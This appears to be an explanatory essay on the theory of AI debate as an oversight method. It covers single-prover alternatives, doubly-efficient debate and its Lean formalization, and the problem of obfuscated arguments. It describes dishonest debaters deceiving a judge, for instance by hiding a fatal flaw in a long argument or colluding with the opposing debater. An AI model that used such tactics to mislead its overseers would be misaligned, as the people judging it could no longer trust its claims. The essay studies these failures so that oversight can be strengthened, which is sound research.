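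The last step is the weakest, because we can know things about a function without seeing inside it. Human judgment is one particular function, and it is very unlike a random one, since similar questions tend to get similar answers. If human judgment has some property, a theorem about all oracles with that property is as useful for oversight as a theorem about all oracles.

UK AISI's team allows for this. It offers the rule as a heuristic, says someone may find an application that breaks it, and restricts it to settings where the verifiers are people or something like them. It also considers the condition necessary but not sufficient, because an oracle that everyone can query represents the limits of human intuition but not those of machines.

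### Robust computations

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, found two properties that let a single prover succeed. One is the robustness of the computation. They call a computation ε-robust if, on every input, its output stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. If later questions depend on earlier answers, the computation continues from the changed answers, and all the changes count toward the ε limit.

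Suppose the caffeine study involves a million expert judgments, and its conclusion would survive the reversal of any 5 percent of them. Alice lists all the questions with their answers. She sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, made with a hash tree, which lets her reveal single entries later but not change them. She then uses a 1992 protocol by Joe Kilian to prove that she knows a list with this fingerprint and that the computation, when run with the answers on the list, reaches her conclusion. This proof doesn't involve the expert, so the trouble with oracles doesn't arise. Finally, the judge picks 40 entries at random and asks the expert those questions.

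If more than 5 percent of Alice's answers are false, the probability that all 40 checks miss the false ones is at most 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 percent. If 5 percent or fewer are false, robustness guarantees that her conclusion is still right. In general, the judge asks 2/ε questions, regardless of how many the computation requires, and repeating the protocol reduces the error.

Because the protocol relies on cryptography, it protects only against cheaters limited to polynomial time, and only if the hash function is as hard to break as cryptographers believe. This is a modest concession, since any real AI system has limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give two protocols that work against cheaters with unlimited power. These build on interactive proofs of proximity, in which a judge reads a few entries of a long string and rejects if the string is far from every acceptable one. The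 judge still asks the expert few questions, but its own running time now grows with the number of wrong answers the computation can tolerate.

The table below compares the four protocols in their paper. D is the circuit's depth, and d is the number of successive levels of questions. In the first two rows, the chance of accepting a false claim is at most 2^(−σ).

| Condition | Queries by the judge | Rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors | Cheaters covered |
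|---|---|---|---|
| ε-robust, no question depends on an earlier answer | about σ/ε | D | All |
| ε-robust, d levels of questions | about σd/ε | dD | All |
| ε-robust, any order of questions | about 1/ε | Constant | Polynomial-time |
| Low-degree oracle | 1 | Constant | Polynomial-time |

Robustness is a demanding requirement. Chen and colleagues motivate their work with an example from the 2023 debate paper, a legal contract in which every passage has to be right. A check that accepts only if all 1,000 passages pass isn't robust, because changing one answer turns an acceptance into a rejection.

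They suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for instance by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority. This works well against reviewers who make random mistakes, but Alice chooses where to put her false answers. Suppose we ask about each of the 1,000 passages in 11 different wordings. Six false answers out of 11,000 can then flip the majority on one passage and change the verdict. So ε must be below 6/11,000, and the protocol needs more than 3,600 queries, compared with 1,000 for asking about each passage once.

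Tasks that average over many judgments look more promising, although a meta-analysis can still depend on a few large trials. The relevant quantity is the size of the smallest set of answers that would flip the result if changed. Fractional block sensitivity, a measure from query complexity, is close to this quantity.

An honest Alice can fail the spot checks even when robustness keeps her conclusion correct despite her errors. The judge rejects if any of the 40 answers differs from the expert's, so an Alice who mispredicts the expert 5 percent of the time passes only about 13 percent of the time. The judge could tolerate a few mismatches, but the guarantees would then need a new analysis.

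### Oracles with algebraic structure

Chen and colleagues' other condition restricts the oracle and places no limit on how fragile the computation can be. The oracle must have low degree, which means that for any given length, its answers to questions up to that length agree with a polynomial over a finite field, and the polynomial's degree is at most a fixed power of that length. (A finite field is a finite number system with the usual arithmetic, such as the numbers modulo 101.) The parties must also be able to query this polynomial at any point of the field, including points that don't correspond to a question.

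Alice commits to two polynomials, G and F. G encodes the computation's questions to the oracle, so that G(1) is the first question, G(2) the second, and so on. F encodes the answers. She proves, again with Kilian's protocol, that the computation accepts given these answers. The judge then picks a random point u, Alice reveals G(u) and F(u), and the judge checks with one query that the oracle's answer to G(u) is F(u).

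One query is enough because a single false answer makes F a different polynomial from the true one, and two different low-degree polynomials disagree almost everywhere. With a million questions and an oracle of degree 20, they agree on at most about 20 million points. In a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, the judge picks one of those points with probability about 6 in 10³².

But G(u) is usually not a question anyone could read. As with the 17 in Shamir's proof, this is where the protocol fails for a human expert. Chen and colleagues have in mind databases such as the web, since any table of zeros and ones extends to a low-degree polynomial. The judge makes only one query, but answering it requires evaluating that polynomial at an arbitrary point, which in general means combining every entry in the table.

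### Signed answers

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes another protocol that needs only one prover. The oracle digitally signs each answer together with its question. Alice then proves that she holds a complete record of the computation in which every answer has a valid signature. The judge can check the proof quickly without querying the oracle, so the computation doesn't have to be robust. Like the other cryptographic protocols, this one assumes that a cheater can't break the cryptography. It also requires someone trustworthy to hold the signing key.

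Signed answers suit an oracle that is a laboratory instrument or a database on secure hardware. When the oracle is a human expert, signatures spare the judge work but save little overall, because the expert has to answer and sign every query in the computation. In debate, Alice only has to predict those answers, and a human confirms one or a few.

Signatures can provide secrecy, which a second debater can't. Suppose a drug company wants to convince a partner that its molecule passes certain tests without revealing the molecule. The partner can't ask the laboratory about the molecule without learning what it is. Chiesa and colleagues prove that adding a second debater doesn't solve this in general. If it did, one could merge the second debater and the judge into a single verifier and get a single-prover protocol that keeps the secret. An argument with altered oracle answers, like the one about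 the two experts, rules out such a protocol.

### Does debate need equal and honest debaters?

Chen and colleagues object to debate itself, arguing that it requires two AI models with the same abilities, one of which is truthful, and that real models may not meet these conditions.

Not every debate protocol needs equally able debaters. The definition that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use allows a very unequal contest, because it puts no limit on the dishonest debater's computing power. The honest debater must still be able to carry out the computation and find a false step, and it may lose to an argument whose flaw it can't find. Some other protocols do need well-matched debaters. Cross-examination, for example, relies on Bob being able to predict how copies of Alice will answer.

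The objection about truthfulness is stronger. Soundness means that Bob has a strategy that defeats every false claim. If the actual Bob misses the flaw, or has learned to cooperate with Alice, the theorem does not guarantee that a false claim will be rejected. The real advantage of a single-prover protocol is that it rejects false claims however Alice behaves.

Supporters of debate reply that they expect training to produce honesty rather than assuming it, since Bob earns reward by winning and exposing a real flaw is a reliable way to win. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Marie Davidsen Buhl and colleagues, states the assumptions behind this explicitly. A developer must show that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do much better with any other strategy, and that the system makes few mistakes in any such equilibrium.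 Good human input is a separate assumption. This is better than simply assuming that one debater is truthful, but it depends on claims about training that may be just as hard to establish.

Even without Bob, someone also has to train an Alice that can do the task and prove that she did. Chen and colleagues assume that the judge has a description of the computation and only lacks the time to run it. Their open problems include tasks that nobody knows how to specify. Debate can partly handle such tasks, because Alice may propose the plan herself, as long as people could check each step of her justification. In the caffeine example, the researcher could ask only the question and let Alice work out how to answer it.

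### Which oracles allow a single prover?

The question becomes well-posed once we fix a class of oracles, the length of the computation, the number of queries the judge may make, the judge's allowed error and the cheater's computing power. Barbara and colleagues settled it for random oracles and computations of arbitrary form by showing that the judge can't reduce its work by more than a constant factor. For low-degree oracles, one query is enough against polynomial-time cheaters. Barbara and colleagues left open whether a single prover can also save the judge work when the oracle is a random low-degree polynomial and the cheater has unlimited computing power.

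Chen and colleagues would like to extend their result to "learnable" oracles, those that a simple machine learning model could imitate. The problem isn't well-posed until someone specifies which models count, but the example of the two experts suggests checking whether the class contains pairs of oracles that differ on a single question, where the judge can't tell in advance which question it is. If it does, a single prover can't save the judge much work on computations that depend on every answer. The argument doesn't apply to low-degree polynomials, because they contain no such pairs.

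Human judgment seems to allow for two experts who agree on almost every question but differ on one. Two lawyers can agree on 999 clauses of a contract and disagree about the last, and their judgments on the first 999 may not tell us which of them we have hired. If so, a single prover can help with human judgment only when the task is robust, or when we know enough about our expert to rule out that they would judge as the other lawyer does.

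We can't learn from a theorem which real tasks are robust, and Chen and colleagues leave that question to future work. One could test a finished meta-analysis by searching for the smallest set of expert judgments whose reversal changes its conclusion. Reversing judgments at random would be easier, but it would make the meta-analysis look more robust than it is, because a dishonest Alice wouldn't choose them at random.

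## Honest debaters who run in polynomial time: doubly-efficient debate

In the PSPACE theorem, Bob catches every lie because he has unlimited computing power. A real Bob would have to find the false step with limited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues addressed this problem in their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024. They proved that for many computations, the honest debater needs to do little more work than running the computation once to beat a liar who has unlimited computing power.

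The definition of doubly-efficient debate specifies three quantities for a debate protocol: the running time of the honest debaters, the running time of the judge, and the number of queries the judge makes to the oracle. The protocol also includes an honest strategy for each side, and the debaters' time limit applies only to these strategies. If the right answer is "yes", Alice's honest strategy must produce a "yes" verdict with probability at least c, whatever Bob does. If the right answer is "no", Bob's honest strategy must keep the probability of a "yes" verdict at or below s, whatever Alice does, where s < 1/2 < c.

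"Doubly-efficient" means that the honest debaters run in polynomial time and that the judge's running time grows at most linearly with the length of the question and of a single query. The number of queries is ideally constant. The definition formalizes the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

### Writing out the whole computation

Suppose first that the expert always gives the same answer to the same question. The protocol then works like gate-checking, with the T steps of a program in place of the gates. Alice writes down the result of every step, predicting the expert's answers where the program asks for them. Bob names a step he says is wrong, along with the earlier entries it depends on. The judge checks only that step, and consults the real expert if the step is a question to the expert.

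Unlimited computing power doesn't help a liar here. The program and the expert determine each step from the earlier ones, so only the true record has no invalid steps. Any record that ends in the wrong answer must therefore contain a step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones. Bob finds one by running the program himself and looking for the first entry that differs from his own.

This is Theorem 5.3 in the paper. The honest debaters run in time O(T log T), and the judge runs in time O(l log T), where l is the length in bits of a question to the expert. The judge makes O(1) queries, which in this protocol means at most one, and the honest side always wins. The log T factors come from bookkeeping, since it takes log T bits to name one of T positions. If the program has a million steps and the question is 2,000 characters long (16,000 bits), the judge's algorithm may have to handle 16,000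 entries with a 20-bit address each, or about 40 kilobytes of addresses. The person answering the question only has to read the 2,000 characters.

The theorem assumes the judge may skip most of what Alice wrote. For a judge who reads everything, Brown-Cohen and colleagues return to the halving game. In Theorem 5.1, the debaters run in O(T log T) time, and the judge runs in O(S log T) time and makes O(1) queries, where S is the amount of memory the program uses. For a program with a million steps and a megabyte of memory, the judge reads about 20 snapshots of that memory, or 20 megabytes in total.

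The halving game is feasible here because the program finishes in polynomial time, so Bob can rerun the disputed parts of the computation. His total work is at most about twice that of the original run.

Even without an oracle, the second debater reduces the judge's work. The judge's time grows with S in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' debate protocol, but with S² in the best known single-prover protocol, by Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum. When the debate paper was written, it was an open question whether a single prover could match the debate bound.

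### When experts disagree

Real experts don't always agree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model a question to human judgment as picking a person at random and asking that person. If 75 percent of methodologists would say that caffeine study 212 has a clear flaw, Alice could honestly enter either "flawed" or "not flawed". Bob can no longer prove that she lied by showing that Alice's answer differs from his, so she could write down whichever answer helps her.

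The protocol for random answers therefore has Alice state a probability instead, here 0.75. The two debaters then settle the entry with a joint coin flip, in which each supplies a number between 0 and 1, say 0.62 and 0.55. They add the numbers and drop the whole part, which leaves 0.17. Because 0.17 is below 0.75, the entry becomes "flawed". A result above 0.75 would have made it "not flawed". The result is uniformly random if one debater picks a number uniformly at random and the other chooses without seeing it, so one honest debater is enough to prevent bias. To keep each debater from seeing the other's number before choosing, the protocol collects the numbers from separate copies of the debaters, as in cross-examination.

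At each step, Bob can accept Alice's probability or abort the debate. If he aborts, the judge asks many people that question, and Alice wins if the share who say "flawed" is close enough to her 0.75. If Bob never aborts, the last entry is the verdict, and the debate uses no human answers.

Even an unchallenged debate can end in the wrong verdict, because the program is random. The theorem assumes only that the program, run with real experts, gives the right answer with probability at least 2/3.

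### Many small errors

The judge can only estimate a probability to within some margin, so Alice can misstate each of her probabilities by less than that margin. If the program asks 10,000 questions, misstating every probability by a tenth of a percentage point might change the outcome. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule this out with a condition on the program.

Write O for the real experts, O′ for any other group, and M for the program. M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every input x and every O′,

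|P[M says yes on x with O] − P[M says yes on x with O′]| ≤ K · (the largest difference between O and O′ in the probability of "yes" to any one question).

In other words, if no expert probability moves by more than 1 percentage point, the program's output probability moves by at most K points.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast an average with a parity check. A program that picks one of 1,000 questions at random and repeats the expert's answer says "yes" with a probability equal to the average probability of a "yes" across the questions, so K is 1. The parity program accepts if the number of "yes" answers among the 1,000 is even. If the expert always says "no", the program always accepts. If each "no" becomes a "yes" with probability 0.001, it accepts only about 57 percent of the time. A change of 0.1 percentage points in the probability of each answer therefore changes the probability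 of accepting by about 43 points, so K is more than 400. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that it's almost meaningless to ask for a statistic like parity when the answers are uncertain.

The proof treats Alice's shading as a change of experts. Bob aborts whenever one of her probabilities is clearly wrong. If he never aborts, then with high probability the debate is a run of the program with different experts, whose probabilities all lie within 1/d of the real ones. The protocol sets d to 150K, so the Lipschitz condition limits the effect on the output to 1/150.

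Theorem 6.2 then lets the debaters run in time O(K²T log T) and the judge run in time O(K² + l log T), with O(K²) queries. The judge says "yes" with probability at least 3/5 if the right answer is "yes", and at most 2/5 if it is "no". The 2/5 is the sum of 1/3 for the program's mistakes, 1/150 for shading, and 1/25 and 1/50 for unlucky samples. By the same arithmetic as for the 101 reviewers, the majority verdict of 101 independent debates is correct about 98 percent of the time.

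The K² arises for the same reason that halving a poll's margin of error takes four times as many respondents. A program that is K times as sensitive needs a margin of error K times as small, and so K² times as many answers.

Every program that runs for T steps is K-Lipschitz for some K of at most about T, because each step can add at most one error. But when K equals T, the theorem allows on the order of T² human answers, while running the program with real experts takes at most T. The protocol saves human effort only when K grows more slowly than √T. Some ordinary programs don't meet this condition. For example, K is roughly √n for a majority vote among n people who are almost evenly split.

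The ICML slides by Brown-Cohen and colleagues omit this condition. Their informal theorem states that a constant number of human queries is enough for any problem that a probabilistic algorithm can solve in time T.

### A contract with a thousand passages

The contract that motivates the paper is a bad case for the theorem. Suppose a program asks one reviewer about each of 1,000 passages and accepts the contract if all 1,000 approve. A good contract always passes if reviewers always approve good passages, but if each approval becomes 0.01 percentage points less likely, the chance of acceptance falls by about 9.5 points. K is therefore close to 1,000, far above √1,000 (about 32).

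It helps to have the program ask 101 people about each passage and go with the majority. If 90 percent of reviewers would approve each good passage, the contract passes almost every time, and it keeps passing until the approval rate falls to about 65 percent. K is below 4 for this contract.

The same repetition worked poorly for single-prover proofs, because Alice could concentrate six false answers on one passage and flip its majority. In a debate, Alice has to state the probability from which each answer is drawn, and Bob can challenge any probability that is clearly wrong. So she can still misstate every probability slightly, but she can't completely falsify the answers to a few questions.

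### Twenty million answers to one question

When K doesn't depend on T, O(K²) is a constant, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe their results as verifying long computations with a constant amount of human judgment. We can calculate that constant from the protocol as printed, in which the judge collects 192d² log 100 answers after a challenge. With K = 1, d is 150, and with the natural logarithm this comes to 19.9 million answers, all to the same question, such as whether study 212 has a clear flaw. If K is 2, the number is about 80 million.

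So with K = 1 and these constants, the protocol can save human answers only on programs with more than about 20 million questions. The version with 101 reviewers per passage has 101,000, so putting all of them to people would take far fewer human answers than settling one challenge this way.

Most of the 20 million comes from loose estimates in the proof. The paper bounds sampling errors with a version of the Chernoff bound. With Hoeffding's inequality, which is just as standard, the judge needs one-sixth as many answers, about 3.3 million. We can also let Alice shade more. If d is 20K instead of 150K, shading can change the output by up to 1/20, and the rest of the proof still works unchanged. The judge then needs about 59,000 answers when K = 1, and the honest side wins with probability at least 0.55 instead of 0.6. That is still a large survey about one methodological flaw, but programs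 with a few hundred thousand expert questions could now benefit.

The debaters face demanding requirements too. In the proof, the honest debater estimates each probability by sampling predicted answers, nearly 50 million per step for a program with 1,000 steps. A language model might be able to state the probability directly, but the proof requires the honest Alice to be within 1/(8d) of the truth, which is 1/1,200 for K = 1 (d = 150). If 75 percent of experts would call the study flawed, she has to say something between 74.92 and 75.08 percent. With d = 20, she may be off by about 0.6 percentage points.

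### The computer-checked proof

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also formalized Theorem 6.2 in Lean, which lets a computer check every step of the proof. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) calls the theorem fairly simple and the paper "just a baby step". The formalization was mainly a way to learn the current version of Lean.

The Lean proof establishes that the honest side wins often enough, and it counts the queries each player makes, but it doesn't cover everything in the printed theorem. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the summary that accompanies the code, only oracle queries count as time, and the proof does not yet deal with memory. The proof also omits the joint coin flip. In the code Irving posted, the protocol itself draws the random answer from Alice's stated probability, so the computer has not checked the argument that one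 honest debater keeps the coin fair.

The Lean version uses different constants from the printed protocol, and the paper advises readers to trust the Lean ones if in doubt. The 20 million answers therefore come from the printed protocol's constants, and the theorem doesn't depend on them. In both versions, the honest side succeeds with probability 3/5. Irving remarked that all that matters about this number is that it is above 1/2.

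The Lean version also defines Lipschitz differently, which makes its theorem slightly stronger. Its K has to hold only for the input under debate, while the paper's K has to hold for every possible input. For the contract with 101 reviewers per passage, K is below 4 when 90 percent of reviewers approve each passage, but more than 20 when about 65 percent do, because the outcome is then close. Under the paper's definition, a program has to use the larger number even when it is checking the contract with 90 percent approval.

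### When Alice proposes the plan

In the theorems so far, someone gives the debaters the program to run. Two more theorems cover problems in which Alice proposes a solution, called a witness, and the program only checks it. For the caffeine question, the witness could be a research plan with a justification for each step. The program would check the justifications and then carry out the plan.

The protocol needs one extra move. Alice states her witness, and the debate continues as before about whether the program accepts it. Theorem 7.1 applies this to fixed expert answers and problems in NP, with the checking program allowed to query the oracle. Theorem 7.2 applies it to random answers and to MA, the counterpart of NP in which the checking program may toss coins and make occasional errors. The bounds are those of Theorems 5.3 and 6.2. (The paper prints a debater time of O(T) for Theorem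 7.1, but its proof just reuses the earlier protocol, which takes O(T log T).)

If no acceptable witness exists, Bob can refute whatever Alice offers without a witness of his own. If one exists, the theorems assume that the honest Alice already has it, so her running time doesn't include the search. In the Facebook example, Alice can efficiently defend the list of 300 mutual friends if she has it, but finding that list may be infeasible. If she can't find it, she loses the debate even though the right answer is "yes".

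An Alice trained this way may therefore fail to defend true claims because she couldn't solve the problem. For oversight, this is better than the developer accepting a bad plan, but it means a "no" verdict shows only that this Alice didn't produce an acceptable plan.

### The whole argument has to exist

All five theorems require a complete argument of polynomial length that people could check step by step if they had enough time. The judge can skip nearly all of it, but the honest debaters have to work through the whole argument. Except in the halving game, Alice also has to write it all out.

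This is a serious restriction for a model that has learned shortcuts. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a problem whose human-checkable argument is about as long as the model's whole pretraining dataset. The model may have learned a rule of thumb from that data that solves the problem in far fewer steps. But it can't take part in a real debate if it has to reconstruct trillions of steps to defend its quick, correct answer.

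*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses the extended Church–Turing thesis to answer the objection that some AI reasoning may have no human-checkable version. Under this hypothesis, a standard computer can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgment and AI reasoning are both computations, so on this view the human-checkable version would be at most polynomially longer than the AI's. But if its length grows as the cube of the AI version's, 10,000 steps of AI reasoning would correspond to a trillion steps in the human-checkable version.

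The reply also establishes less than debate needs. People could already check a neural network's arithmetic one step at a time, since each step is a multiplication or an addition, but this would only confirm that the network produced the answer. Showing that the answer is right would also require justifying what the network learned in training, which may mean going back to the data. No theorem about debate establishes how long such a justification would be for medicine or contract law.

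### Debaters who mispredict the expert

Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debaters could succeed with an oracle that is only approximately correct. The protocol for fixed answers allows them no errors. If Alice predicts each of 1,000 answers correctly with probability 0.999, and her errors are independent, she gets them all right only 37 percent of the time. A dishonest Bob who knows the real answers can use a single wrong answer of hers to beat her, even if it makes no difference to her conclusion.

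Theorem 6.2 already allows the honest debater to be off by up to 1/(8d) on every probability, so an oracle with small errors everywhere is good enough. Large errors on a few questions are harder to handle. If Alice is honest, the judge could correct each of her errors and let her continue, using one human answer per error. But this doesn't help an honest Bob who mispredicts the same question that Alice lies about, because her false answer looks right to him.

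Later work has mostly not addressed this question. In their 2026 model, Li and colleagues still give both debaters exact access to the oracle. Chen and colleagues allow for wrong answers in a robust computation, but their single prover can fail a spot check if it mispredicts the expert. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* deals with mistakes by the judge, and its equilibrium result applies to debaters with unlimited computing power.

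To make the question precise, we could assume that the debaters' oracle is wrong on at most 5 percent of questions, specify whether those questions are random or chosen by an adversary, and ask whether a protocol exists that uses a fixed number of human queries. A proof could then settle the question, but we would still have to measure real models to learn which kind of error they make.

### Problems without a full transcript

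Their other question, which has received much more attention, was whether an honest debater can have an efficient strategy when no human-checkable transcript of polynomial length exists. The 2023 paper calls for "some intermediate model", so part of the work has been to find a precise version of the question.

Later papers replaced the transcript with a decomposition. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, Bob selects one, and they repeat this until a person can judge what is left, so nobody has to write out the branches that Bob doesn't select. The prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues handles stable decompositions, in which small errors in the subclaims don't change the answer much. Li and colleagues cover the same class of problems with guarantees for every input. Both results depend on stability, but they cover some problems that doubly-efficient debate can't reach.

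In the simplest protocol of this kind, which has no such condition, Bob picks the subclaim he believes is false and the debate continues on that subclaim. This protocol fails because Alice can split a false claim into subclaims in such a way that both debaters know one of them must be false, but neither knows which.

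## Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

In recursive debate, Alice splits her claim into q subclaims and answers each, so that the answers together imply the claim. Bob picks an answer he believes is wrong, and Alice splits that subclaim the same way. After d rounds, the judge checks the remaining claim.

With ten subclaims per split and six rounds, the full argument has a million claims at the bottom level. Alice writes down 60 claims, and the judge checks one. Even with two rounds, she can write far less than the full argument, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains. Suppose Alice reaches her answer in 1,000 steps, each relying on a rule of thumb she learned in training, and justifying one use of a rule takes another 1,000 steps that people can judge. In doubly-efficient debate, she would have to write out a million steps. In recursive debate, she writes her own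 1,000, Bob disputes one, and she justifies only that one, for a total of 2,000.

Bob's job gets harder, though, because he no longer has a full transcript to compare with his own run of the program. In every round, he has to recognize a false subclaim before seeing how Alice supports it. If he picks a true one, Alice can defend it honestly to the end and win.

### Debates about icebergs and trains

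*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported how people had fared at this game. Barnes and Christiano had continued the physics debates that produced the iceberg argument. The debaters were project collaborators and contractors who knew more physics than the judges. The judges were recruited through Positly, an online service, and at first many judged badly, partly because they weren't paying attention. Barnes and Christiano then accepted only people who got all five critical reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics problem wrong. The second condition was meant to exclude people who could solve the debated problems alone.

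Dishonest debaters had several ways to win, and Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to block them one at a time. Some debaters evaded criticism, so each round became a list of claims and objections, one of which the next round had to address. Some made true but misleading claims, so the opponent could also dispute whether the claims supported the answer. Others stalled by returning to the same question, so the debater who chose where the debate went next now lost a small part of their score. Barnes explained in a podcast interview with Filan (2021) that an honest debater who knows where the mistake is recovers the lost points by winning, while a debater who attacks a sound argument keeps losing points and never reaches a mistake.

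Barnes and Christiano also switched to a logarithmic score. Suppose a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true, and the dishonest debater puts it at 99.99 percent. If the judge just picks the better forecast after learning the truth, the dishonest debater wins 98 percent of the time. Under the logarithmic score, the exaggerated forecast earns about 0.02 points more than the honest one when the claim is true and 5.3 points less when it is false, so the honest forecast scores higher on average.

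Even under these rules, a dishonest debater could often build what Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument, one with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Being able to choose the next step doesn't help an honest debater who doesn't know which one to choose. Barnes and Christiano published examples about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. In each, they couldn't tell from the early splits which half contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it except to check every claim.

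Honest arguments looked much the same. Barnes and Christiano laid out two, and each had reached around 30 claims with less than half of the argument expanded. At the lowest level of these arguments, the debaters' largest disagreement was over whether a claim was about 100 percent or 96 percent likely. That gap matters in a long argument, because if 30 claims must all hold and each has an independent 96 percent chance, the conclusion has only a 29 percent chance. But a judge would often have to be at least 99 percent sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

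They believed that one could build such arguments for every physics question they had studied. The evidence is thin. Barnes told Filan that they had not robustly shown it by experiment, and that they had mostly written some of these arguments and looked them over. Nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write in their prover-estimator paper that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work and is probably where debates tend to end up in some settings. The debates show that capable people trying to win can come up with the tactic, but they provide little evidence of how often it succeeds.

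### A number that everyone knows is composite

Factoring gives a cleaner example, because a computer can show that a number is composite without finding a factor. If N is a prime above 2, then 2^(N−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. For N = 91, the remainder is 64, so 91 isn't prime, but the test doesn't produce its factors, 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test refines this idea and quickly handles numbers with hundreds of digits. No known algorithm for ordinary computers finds the factors in polynomial time.

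Suppose Alice claims that 999,981,999,937 is prime. If it were composite, it would have a factor other than 1 no larger than its square root, which is just under a million. So she claims that it has no such factor below a million, and she splits this claim into ten: no factor below 100,000, none from 100,000 to 199,999, and so on. Bob runs the primality test and knows that one of these claims is false. To win, he must pick the range that contains the smaller factor, 999,979, then the tenth of that range that contains it, and so on. His six choices are the digits of that factor, so he has to know the factor to know which choices to make.

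If Bob guesses, he picks the false subclaim with probability 1/q in each round, so he reaches the false claim at the end with probability 1/q^d. With q = 10 and d = 6, he catches Alice in one debate out of a million on average. If Alice gains 1 point for a win and loses 1 point for a loss, she averages 0.999998 points per debate by lying and at most 1 by telling the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that training would have to run about q^d debates before Bob caught a single flaw.

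A laptop can factor a 12-digit number instantly, so a real Bob wouldn't need to guess here. Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes that is far too large for a laptop to factor. Alice can split the range of numbers up to its square root into tenths, then split the disputed tenth into tenths, and so on until a single number is left. This takes 309 rounds and about 3,100 short claims, which a computer can easily handle. Bob's chance of guessing right is 1 in 10³⁰⁹.

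The judge can't fix this by siding with Bob whenever he says there is a flaw he can't find. Suppose Alice truthfully claims that RSA-2048 is composite, and supports this with a primality test and a proof that the test works. A dishonest Bob can make the same objection as an honest Bob, that some step must be wrong but he doesn't know which. Accepting this objection would let Bob defeat any long argument, even a correct one, but rejecting it would let obfuscated arguments succeed. Barnes has since stressed that she always saw this as a problem of completeness, because a judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

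Barnes and Christiano don't expect primality itself to cause trouble. An honest Alice could point out that finding a mistake in a short proof is much easier than factoring a 617-digit number, so Bob's failure to find a mistake is evidence that the proof is right. In their physics debates, they saw no such obvious difference between the honest arguments and the dishonest ones.

### What the example proves

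*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* models the problem using an oracle that stands for everything the debaters have learned and can answer "I don't know". In the worst case, it gives this answer for every subclaim in Alice's argument. Alice fills in answers anyway, and exactly one of them is wrong. Bob can find the error only by checking them all, which takes as much work as the full argument that recursion was meant to avoid. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead describe the obstacle as a limit on computing power, where neither debater can feasibly work out which one of Alice's answers is wrong.

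For factoring, we can prove this if we assume that no polynomial-time algorithm has more than a negligible chance of factoring the product of two large random primes. This assumption is standard in cryptography, and RSA encryption depends on it. It implies that every polynomial-time Bob loses nearly all recursive debates in which Alice claims that such a number is prime and splits the possible factors into ranges. Alice splits the ranges mechanically, so a computer can play her side. Whenever Bob reaches the false claim at the end, his choices identify a factor. If he won more than a negligible share of these debates, we could therefore use him to factor such numbers more often than the assumption allows.

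Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, but the failure doesn't depend on factoring alone. A cryptographic hash function that turns 300-bit inputs into 256-bit outputs must give at least two inputs the same output, because there are more inputs than outputs. Both debaters know this, but the function's designers tried to make such a pair infeasible to find. Alice can claim that no such pair exists and split the possible pairs into groups.

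The theorem covers only a protocol in which Bob just picks subclaims. It doesn't rule out one in which he may present the primality test as a counterargument. Barnes and Christiano drew a broader conclusion by analogy, without proving it: with polynomial-time debaters, we can essentially trust only answers in MA, which have arguments short enough for the debaters to write out and check. They made an exception for robust arguments, which go wrong only if they contain many flaws. For example, if at least five of the ten answers must be wrong whenever a claim is false, a Bob who guesses will pick a wrong answer at least half the time in each round, and in all six rounds of at least one debate in 64 on average.

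### Perhaps such arguments are rare

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) introduced a protocol meant to get around obfuscated arguments. In a comment under the post, Barnes praised the technical work but said it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether these arguments are a problem for recursive methods. She described two kinds of hope. The first is that obfuscated arguments are rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for most claims or because an honest debater usually has a better argument.

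Barnes and Christiano gave a general recipe for constructing arguments whose flaw neither debater can find, illustrated here with a simplified version of their logical example. To defend a false claim F, Alice takes a statement B that neither debater can settle, and splits F into "F or B" and "F or not B". Together these imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of the two is false, but Bob can't tell which without knowing whether B is true. With 20 such statements, Alice can split F into about a million claims, of which exactly one is false.

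This seems to work for any F, but the debate has to end with a claim that a person can judge. If people could settle each of the 20 statements, Bob could predict their answers and find the false claim. If people can't settle them, the judge can't decide the final claim either. So Alice needs statements that are too hard for Bob but break down into pieces a person can check, with too many pieces for Bob to go through. Ranges of possible factors have this property. It's much less clear that questions about icebergs do, and Barnes now finds it plausible that her recipe fails under fairly weak assumptions about what the debaters know.

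Factoring is also unusual because partial progress is of so little use. Many tasks ask for the best design or plan, and in those Bob can often improve on Alice's answer if he has more computing time. One can then give the debaters different amounts of time and see whether the verdict changes, as a reply under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests. This doesn't work for factoring, because Bob still finds nothing with ten times as much time.

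The other reason for hope is that debaters can usually support what they know with a short argument that doesn't depend on every detail. Barnes thinks counterexamples are easy to find, and mentions one from Christiano, a model that learns to translate between two languages without ever seeing a translation. It learns from patterns across an enormous amount of text, and may have no short argument that a given translation is correct. But it might also be hard to defend a wrong translation for long without contradicting oneself. Barnes allows that counterexamples may be relatively rare, and that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better by relying on several independent lines of evidence.

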